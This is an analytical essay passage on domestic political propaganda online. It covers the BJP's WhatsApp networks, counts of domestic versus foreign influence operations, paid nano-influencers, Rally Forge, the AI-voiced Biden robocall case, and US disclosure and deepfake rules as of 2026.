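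Woolley's interviewees said that these forwarding limits helped the BJP. To get a message into 400 groups, one volunteer forwarding to five chats at a time has to forward it 80 times, or 400 times if the message has already been widely forwarded. A party that already has a member in every group can have each member post it once. The BJP claimed to have members in millions of groups, while a new party would have had to build its network under the new rules.

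A BJP data analyst gave Woolley's team another explanation. In *Propaganda digital* (2022), the Portuguese edition of an essay for the *Journal of Democracy*, Woolley reports the analyst's claim that groups from the mid-2010s were exempt from later WhatsApp rules, such as those on recruiting members. If this exemption was the main advantage, WhatsApp could end it by applying the same rules to every group. An advantage built through years of recruiting would be harder to undo. Both explanations come from people who worked for the party and had some reason to exaggerate its reach.

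Better evidence comes from the 2024 general election. Rest of World (2024), a technology news site, and Digital Witness Lab, a Princeton research group, spent five months studying the BJP's WhatsApp groups in Mandi, a Himalayan town with 26,000 people at the last census. BJP-affiliated administrators ran more than 400 groups there, including groups for farmers, doctors and particular castes, and a party worker said he had 500 volunteers. The party's social media chief for the state said the party started building the network in 2014 and completed it before the 2017 state elections. The network was therefore in place before WhatsApp restricted forwarding, as Woolley's explanation requires.

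But the reporters found that people got around the limits by copying a message and pasting it into another chat. Any party can do that, so the limits may have added little to the BJP's advantage. A newer WhatsApp feature, Communities, may have added more, because it lets an administrator send one message to many groups at once and is much less useful to a party with no groups to connect. One BJP volunteer in Mandi had set up five communities containing hundreds of groups.

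Much of this is ordinary campaigning, such as volunteers openly praising Modi in groups that carry the BJP's name. But BJP volunteers also run "third-party" groups that look independent. A local party leader told Rest of World that material unsuitable for official groups, including disinformation and hate speech, often went there. He showed the reporters an email that he said came from the party's national organizer of such content.

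Digital Witness Lab compared message traffic before and during Modi's inauguration of a Hindu temple in January 2024. Daily messages almost doubled in the official and third-party groups but hardly changed in groups that the party did not run. The sample was only 20 groups in one town, but the difference is hard to explain without an organized campaign. The local leader also said he had made more than a thousand people follow Modi on X, sometimes by taking their phones and doing it for them, a form of manufactured consensus that uses real people instead of bots.

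WhatsApp groups can also influence public platforms. *Researchers detail manipulation of Twitter in 2019 Indian election* (Hendrix, 2021) describes a study by MIT and Cornell Tech researchers that traced some of the Twitter activity in that election to an organized network of hundreds of WhatsApp groups.

The BJP's rivals also use online propaganda, though less effectively. Sophie Zhang, a former data scientist at Facebook, described an "IT cell arms race across parties" in India, which she thought did the Indian people no good (Zhang, 2022). An IT cell is a party's online propaganda unit. Kiran Garimella, who studies WhatsApp at Rutgers University, told Rest of World that the opposition had nothing comparable to the BJP's network. An official of Congress, the main opposition party, said the party preferred to leave more to its state teams.

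The BJP was still expanding its digital workforce in 2026. More than 1.2 million local workers had enrolled in a training program by July, according to Webindia123's *BJP launches nationwide digital training drive for booth workers* (2026). Mehrotra's *Inside an IT cell just for Gen Z* (2026) reports that short rap videos, memes and AI-generated images became a prominent part of the party's output after student protests in July. Congress is also preparing memes and short videos for Uttarakhand's 2027 state election, according to Sethi's *BJP, Congress focus on social media ahead of 2027 polls in Uttarakhand* (2026). The BJP's head start on WhatsApp may matter less in that election because a public video can reach people without anyone posting it in a closed group, but nobody seems to have measured this.

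### Interviews in 12 countries

Mexico, Turkey and India could be unusual. Woolley's widest comparison is the 2022 essay *Digital Propaganda* (its English title). It draws on more than 70 interviews, about six per country, with people who produce or track online manipulation in Brazil, Burma, Egypt, Eritrea, Ethiopia, India, Indonesia, Mexico, the Philippines, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States. The team concentrated on elections and security crises, when it expected more propaganda than usual.

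The interviewees described a general move away from pure automation. Operators were mixing bots with human labor, paying influencers and using encrypted messaging apps. Many no longer maintained tens of thousands of accounts. They placed a few provocative messages where real people would see them, such as a popular Facebook group, and hoped that ordinary users would spread them. Interviewees in Brazil and Egypt said that false stories moved from WhatsApp to Facebook and then to the traditional media.

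Domestic governments and parties were prominent in the accounts Woolley gathered, but the Egyptian case is hard to classify. Interviewees in Egypt told him that marketing firms had worked with groups in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates on government-initiated campaigns that accused Iran, Turkey and Qatar of sponsoring terrorism. The partners and the countries accused were foreign, but if most of the intended readers were Egyptian, the government was also propagandizing its own people.

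### Counting domestic and foreign operations

Woolley and Howard (2017), in *Computational Propaganda Worldwide*, summarized an Oxford team's case studies of nine countries and found that authoritarian governments aimed propaganda at both their own populations and foreign ones. Even in Russia, the standard example of a foreign manipulator, highly automated accounts produced about 45 percent of the domestic Twitter activity the team studied, though some of this automated activity may not have come from the state.

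In their 2017 Oxford inventory, which covered 28 countries, Howard and Bradshaw looked for "cyber troops", their term for teams that work for governments or political parties to manipulate opinion online. They sorted the incidents by whether the audience was domestic or foreign. Domestic audiences were the most common target in both democracies and authoritarian states. They found only a few foreign operations, such as Russia's against the United States and those between China and Taiwan. In 12 of the 16 democracies they identified, political parties were using computational propaganda, often on their own voters.

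Foreign Affairs' *The Real Target of Authoritarian Disinformation* makes the same argument about state-sponsored campaigns and opens with a Russian troll account wishing Vladimir Putin a happy birthday in Russian.

Howard and Bradshaw's count is the best support for the idea that domestic propaganda is more common than foreign propaganda, but it measures only the number of incidents. A small campaign against local dissidents could count as much as all of the Internet Research Agency's work in America. If ten governments each ran 1,000 fake accounts at home and an eleventh ran 20,000 abroad, domestic propaganda would lead ten to one by number of campaigns, but foreign propaganda would lead two to one by number of accounts. Neither ratio would measure how many people saw the propaganda.

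The definition matters too. "Cyber troops" leaves out the hobbyists and small groups that Woolley met during the 2016 US campaign.

Howard and Bradshaw acknowledge gaps in their data. They relied on English-language sources and consulted local experts only after they had found a case. Such a search is more likely to miss a party that spreads lies in Hindi or Turkish than a foreign government that spreads them in English, so the inventory may understate domestic activity. Woolley's early dataset, in *Automating Power* (2016), came from media articles and would have similar gaps. In both datasets, a country with a free press may look worse than one where reporters are afraid to write about the subject.

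Platforms can see much more than journalists can, but their counts of removed networks could still miss most of the operation in India, probably the largest of Woolley's three cases. Facebook removes networks for "coordinated inauthentic behavior", its term for groups of accounts that work together while hiding who is behind them. A BJP volunteer who posts under his own name does not obviously fall under that rule, even if he closely follows instructions from Delhi. On WhatsApp, which belongs to the same company, encryption hides the messages themselves.

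A platform's count also depends on which cases its staff pursue. Zhang caught two national governments using Facebook to manipulate their own citizens. If a single data scientist could add two governments to the count, it presumably missed others. A company might well be slower to act against a ruling party that can regulate it than against a foreign one that can't.

Researchers could avoid some of these problems by starting with what citizens receive. Woolley wrote in 2022 that researchers could study encrypted groups only by interviewing people or joining the groups by hand. Since then, 3,500 people in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh have given researchers more than 5 million messages from 5,953 WhatsApp groups (*Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp*, 2025). Such a sample does not depend on which operations a company chose to expose. It could show how much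 propaganda reaches ordinary users, although researchers would still have to work out who wrote it.

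## Paid influencers, consultants and the rules for domestic propaganda

Federal law forbids foreign nationals, except immigrants with green cards, to contribute or spend money in American elections at any level. A federal court in Washington upheld the ban in 2011, in *Bluman v. FEC*, and the Supreme Court affirmed the decision. But the lower court read the ban narrowly, so foreign nationals may still pay for messages about issues such as immigration or guns, as long as they don't call for a candidate's election or defeat.

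Citizens have far more freedom. Americans can spend unlimited amounts on election messages if they act independently of the candidate, and corporations and unions have been able to do the same since *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010). The Supreme Court has also protected anonymous campaign leaflets and, in many circumstances, lies. Threats, fraud and voter intimidation remain illegal, but no federal law specifically prohibits an American from using fifty fake accounts to praise a senator.

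In 2024, federal prosecutors charged two employees of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, with money laundering and conspiracy to violate the law on registering foreign agents. Prosecutors said the two had secretly sent nearly $10 million to a Tennessee company that paid American commentators to make videos. Several of the commentators said they had not known who was paying, and prosecutors did not charge them. The same secrecy would probably have been legal if the money had come from a wealthy American.

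A policy aimed only at foreign money would have missed nearly everyone Woolley interviewed about the 2016 campaign. One of them, a Republican strategist, told him that bots were a common and legal tactic.

### Nano-influencers

Woolley, who began studying coordinated influencers before the 2020 election, told Democracy Paradox in 2023 that they were "almost the next logical step in computational propaganda". In *Social Media Influencers and the 2020 U.S. Election*, Goodwin, Woolley and Joseff (2020) described how campaigns and outside groups were recruiting people with fewer than 10,000 followers, and quoted a Democratic strategist who said, "We're obsessed." These nano-influencers usually have other jobs, know some of their followers offline and answer comments. Their followers tend to trust them more than they trust celebrities. A campaign can select them by town, age or hobby, and they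 are cheap enough to recruit in large numbers.

The evidence comes from anonymous interviews. *Political Relational Influencers* (Goodwin, Joseff and colleagues, 2023), a later, expanded version of the research, draws on 18 interviews conducted between April 2020 and February 2021. The interviewees were five executives of influencer marketing firms, four political strategists, four influencers, two journalists, two academics and a former member of the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which regulates federal campaign money.

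Several interviewees described an organized, top-down business. A firm profiles its ideal messenger, then searches data scraped from social media for people who fit. One political strategy group had built a database of several hundred thousand influencers. Hiring several smaller influencers also spreads the risk. One executive estimated that ten people with 100,000 followers each cost as much as one person with 3 million, and gave a message ten times the chance of going viral. Woolley told Hendrix that campaigns supply scripts and hashtags.

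But the interviews offer less support for the idea that campaigns buy opinions. A few smaller influencers had earned about $100 a post a handful of times. The larger ones received no money for political posts, only meetings with candidates and other perks. One executive insisted that good influencers "cannot be bought into having opinions." Strategists said it was easier to recruit people for a cause than for a little-known candidate.

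However, only four influencers took part, and the researchers could find only people who had disclosed their ties to campaigns, so the sample probably missed anyone taking money secretly. The study shows how the business works but can't be used to estimate how common hidden payments are.

Campaign finance records from the 2026 elections list much larger payments. English's *Your Favorite Internet Personalities May Be Bought And Paid For By Politicians* cites a New York Times investigation which found that Josh Greene, a left-wing commentator with nearly 800,000 followers, had received payments from at least seven candidates or their affiliated groups. AlterNet's *It's a racket* describes a $100,000 payment from Tom Steyer's campaign for governor of California to an influencer named Espina, which the campaign's records listed as "strategic advice and campaign surrogacy". Neither case is much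 evidence about nano-influencers. Reporters could find these payments because the campaigns had listed them, but a campaign that hires a marketing firm to recruit a thousand small accounts may list only the firm.

These accounts are also hard for platforms to police. Deleting a nano-influencer's account, unlike deleting a bot, silences a real person who may believe what they post. Campaigns usually pay influencers where the platform can't see it, so a paid post looks the same as an unpaid one. An influencer whom a campaign contacts individually may not know that hundreds of others are posting the same message.

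Some people in the business call the practice "digital door-knocking". Goodwin and colleagues object that an influencer reaches thousands of people at once, already has a relationship with them, and often hides the connection that a canvasser would reveal. The hidden connection seems the most important difference. Television advertisements reach far more people than a nano-influencer does, and many voters take political advice from friends, but the audience usually knows that it is watching an advertisement or hearing a friend's opinion.

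### Rally Forge

Rally Forge, a marketing firm in Arizona, used both paid people and fake accounts. In September 2020 The Washington Post reported that Turning Point Action, a conservative youth organization, was paying teenagers in the Phoenix area, some of them minors, to post pro-Trump messages without disclosing the connection. Some of the messages played down the coronavirus or cast doubt on voting by mail. Turning Point Action replied that this was sincere activism by young people.

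Facebook investigated after the report, and on October 8 it banned Rally Forge and removed 200 Facebook accounts, 55 pages and 76 Instagram accounts. It said the firm had worked for Turning Point USA, the sister organization of Turning Point Action, and for a group that promoted trophy hunting. Many of the accounts commented on the pages of news organizations. Some of the newer accounts used slight variations of the names of the people running them.

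Facebook's findings about Rally Forge are better evidence of a consultant's involvement than anything from the 2016 campaign, because Facebook could examine its own records and named both the firm and its clients. By contrast, nobody has established who paid for the 500 accounts that attacked Ted Cruz. But Facebook could only penalize the firm by removing it from its platforms, and it took no action against Turning Point's own pages. Rally Forge's chief executive, Jake Hoffman, won a seat in the Arizona legislature a month later.

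Facebook acted because the accounts were fake. If the teenagers had posted the same messages for the same employer, but only under their own names, Facebook's rule against coordinated inauthentic behavior would have been much harder to apply.

### The fake Biden robocall

Steve Kramer, a political consultant from New Orleans, used robocalls instead of a network of accounts. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary of January 23, 2024, thousands of voters received a call in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them to "save your vote for the November election". Kramer had paid a magician $150 to make the recording, according to *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (Ramer, 2025). He had also worked for Dean Phillips, a Democrat running against Biden, but Phillips's campaign said it knew nothing about the call. Kramer testified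 that he had wanted to warn the country about AI.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled within weeks that existing limits on calls with "artificial" voices also covered AI-generated ones. It later fined Kramer $6 million for disguising the number the calls came from. Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, settled for $1 million.

New Hampshire charged Kramer with 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate, and in June 2025 a jury acquitted him of all 22. His lawyers argued that the voter suppression law did not apply because the Democratic National Committee had not sanctioned the primary. They also said that Biden was not a declared candidate in the primary and that the message never named him.

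In November 2025 Kramer lost a civil suit brought by the League of Women Voters and three voters. He had never appeared in court, so the federal judge ruled against him by default. The court awarded the voters $22,500 and, according to Free Speech For People, which represented the plaintiffs, permanently barred him from similar schemes. The plaintiffs had also sued three companies. Two of them asked the court to dismiss the case, but it refused in March 2025, and all three settled. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Kramer said he would pay neither the judgment nor the FCC's fine.

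Before the trial, Jackson and Martin (2024), in *Forget Deepfakes*, cited the charges as a sign that not every AI problem needs an AI law. The acquittal weakens the example, but the defense relied on the definitions of an election and a candidate, and the prosecution did not fail because of the technology. A new law against deepfakes could have had the same gap. The robocall rules worked better because they apply whether or not anybody is a candidate.

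### Generative AI in campaigns

Jackson and Martin drew on research they had done with Woolley. For *Political Machines*, Martin, Jackson and colleagues (2024) interviewed people in digital politics between January and April 2024. *How Are Political Campaigners in the US Using Generative AI?* (Hendrix, 2024) lists 21 of the interviewees, including eight Democratic consultants, four Republican consultants, three vendors of AI tools and a candidate.

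The researchers concluded that the press had focused too much on AI-made content and too little on using AI to collect and analyze what voters say. Shamaine Daniels, a Pennsylvania candidate, used an AI caller named Ashley that could ask open-ended questions. Software then transcribed and summarized the answers. Daniels said a two-question poll had cost $15,000 in 2023 and that Ashley cost much less. Ashley's longest conversation with a voter lasted about three minutes.

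Ashley had a deliberately robotic voice and told people it was an AI. Jackson and Martin point out that nothing required this except the vendor's own scruples. Most of their interviewees doubted that vendors would show such restraint once deception was proven to work. Even Republicans who were wary of regulation often wanted some limits.

That restraint mostly held in 2024. *Promise and Peril* (Jackson and Harper, 2025), a follow-up based on 20 interviews, found that most misuse of generative AI in that year's elections did not come from campaigns. *Political Machines* does not contradict this, since it mainly covers what professionals expected and how they worked. *Don't Panic Yet*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that politicians' own willingness to lie mattered much more than AI. That argument supports emphasizing domestic sources, but not emphasizing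 computational propaganda.

In a March 2026 survey of 213 members of the American Association of Political Consultants, 57 percent said they used AI daily, up from 34 percent a year earlier (AAPC's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026)). Ninety-one percent considered it unethical to invent voter testimonials with AI and not disclose it, but this is a stated opinion, and people rarely admit in a survey that they approve of fraud. One respondent who had judged the industry's awards that year reported seeing entries with falsified AI video of opposing candidates, so the consultants who submitted them presumably saw little need to hide the practice.

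### What Woolley proposes

Woolley's most specific proposal comes from a 2020 report in which Goodwin and colleagues wrote that paid political influencing "amounts to active, professional electioneering" and should be treated as such. They wanted both the federal government and the platforms to act, and warned that without standard disclosure practices the platforms would struggle to distinguish coordinated campaigns from real grassroots speech. They also complained that the FEC, which could change the requirements, had too few members to do anything. Woolley seems to want an election regulator able to act online, but the summary of the report does not specify what rule it should write, including whether a free T-shirt or a photograph with the candidate would count as payment.

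By 2023 his proposals were broader. He told Democracy Paradox that companies were trying to retrofit platforms designed to sell advertising, and that people should build new ones "with democracy in mind". He praised New Public, which develops ideas for such platforms. He also called for media literacy programs and "reasonable laws", and said the United States had to catch up with the European Union. He did not expect the United States to catch up within a couple of years, and it did not.

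Woolley's argument also implies that platforms should make fuller use of Section 230 and that researchers should have a legal right to see platform data. Section 230, a 1996 law, shields platforms from most liability for what users post. It also protects them when they remove material in good faith, so Facebook needed no new powers to ban Rally Forge. Woolley complained in 2018 that no company had shared any data with his team. The European Union's Digital Services Act now gives approved researchers access to data from the largest platforms, but the United States has no equivalent.

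Building new platforms is the least convincing of these ideas. Propagandists follow the audience, and a well-designed site with few users would not change X or TikTok. It is also unclear which design would keep propaganda out. WhatsApp groups have no trending list to manipulate, yet the BJP built a formidable operation there.

### Free speech, abuse and hidden payments

A disclosure rule would restrict speech less than a ban, but it would still face a free speech objection. The former FEC member told Goodwin and colleagues that the commission was divided over whether requiring influencers to disclose their sponsors would violate the influencers' rights. Some people will stop posting if disclosure exposes them to intimidation, which is a real danger. A progressive influencer in the same study had received several threats of violence, but she was threatened for what she said openly, and a label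 naming her sponsor would have added little to the risk.

Woolley has said that US law on disclosure is unclear because of *Citizens United*. That puts too much blame on the decision. Eight of the nine justices upheld the disclosure requirements in that case, even as the court freed corporations to spend on elections. A disclosure rule that applied only to people paid by a campaign would have a reasonable chance in court. One that covered unpaid supporters would be much harder to defend, and Woolley asked in 2023 what to do about influencers who post only for likes and attention.

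Governments could also use such rules against their opponents. Turkey, where Woolley studied pro-government bots, made spreading "false information" a crime in 2022, punishable by up to three years in prison. Woolley told Hendrix that he understood people's qualms about researchers who label news sites good or bad, and that policy would have to weigh free speech against privacy and safety. His answer leaves open who should enforce the rules. A disclosure rule is safer than a ban on falsehood because no official has to decide what is true, but a hostile regulator could still investigate only one party.

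Woolley concedes that payments made outside the platforms are the hardest practical problem. Treating paid posts as electioneering would help by making the campaign responsible instead of Instagram, which does not know whom the campaign pays. The rule would also have to cover payments that reach the influencers through one or more intermediary firms, or campaigns could use those firms to avoid it.

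### American rules and enforcement in 2026

The FEC has never required influencers to tell their audience that a campaign is paying them. In December 2022 it extended its disclaimer rules to advertisements that someone pays to place on websites, apps and advertising platforms, but it dropped proposed wording that would also have covered paying to promote content. In 2024 it declined to write a rule on AI, saying that the existing ban on fraudulently posing as another campaign already applied, regardless of the technology. The FEC cannot make rules or penalize anyone without a quorum, which it lacked for much of 2020 and lost again in the spring of 2025.

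Some states have gone further. Since 2024, California has required people to disclose in a post about a candidate or ballot measure if a campaign committee paid them for it. The law covers races like Steyer's, so AlterNet's description of an environment with few disclosure requirements fits federal elections better than California's.

More than half the states have laws on deepfakes in campaigns. In 2025 House Republicans tried to impose a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Courts have been a greater obstacle to these laws. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law that required large platforms to block deceptive election deepfakes, because it conflicted with Section 230. The judge also struck down a California law that restricted people from distributing them, because it violated the First Amendment. Most of the consultants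 in the AAPC survey knew of state disclosure laws or proposals, but few had changed their work because of them.

Even the robocall rules may be loosened. Swenson (2026) reports in *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* that in October 2026 the FCC was considering a request from the Club for Growth, a conservative group, to let political organizations make unsolicited calls to cell phones with artificial or prerecorded voices. The group said this would help campaigns reach more voters, including in other languages. Some laws against deceiving and intimidating voters would still apply, but they cover only certain misleading or intimidating calls, whereas the consent rule applies regardless of a call's message.

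Platforms still remove fake accounts. Meta ended its American fact-checking program in 2025 but kept its rule against coordinated inauthentic behavior, and Jackson and Hendrix mention a network of 200,000 accounts that X took down. In November 2025, X began showing the country where an account is based, and users soon found that some popular accounts posing as American patriots were based abroad. The label helps expose this kind of deception, but it doesn't show who is paying the person behind an American account.

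The federal government has closed or cut most of the units that tracked foreign operations. In 2025 the Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, the State Department closed its office for countering foreign disinformation, and the director of national intelligence announced deep cuts to the Foreign Malign Influence Center. These changes have not corrected the imbalance Woolley describes, because they reduced the monitoring of foreign governments without adding any monitoring of American consultants.

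### Rules based on conduct

The rules that have worked best against domestic actors apply regardless of nationality. Facebook's policy forbids networks of fake accounts whether they come from Phoenix or St Petersburg. The robocall rules cover anyone who calls an American cell phone. California's 2019 bot law forbids using a bot to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to influence their votes, wherever the bot's owner lives. It does not cover sockpuppets or influencers.

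Such rules also avoid much of the attribution problem. A platform that forbids fake accounts can remove one without first finding out whether its owner is Russian, only looks Russian, or is an American working for someone abroad. An executive told Goodwin and colleagues that he or she had refused an offer from a representative of the Turkish government, who wanted to hire American influencers to support President Erdogan and would not reveal where the money came from. A rule requiring every paid political influencer to name the original source of the money would apply to that offer and to a secret payment from an American donor.

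A common rule for Americans and foreigners could not replace the ban on foreign spending, because any law that binds Americans has to satisfy the First Amendment. Congress could require citizens to disclose what they spend on independent messages but could not forbid the spending. The rule would also be harder to enforce abroad. A court can summon a consultant in New Orleans, even if he ignores the summons, but the operators of Storm-1516 are mostly beyond its reach. The United States depends on platforms to remove their accounts and on investigators to trace the operation, and it now has fewer of those investigators.
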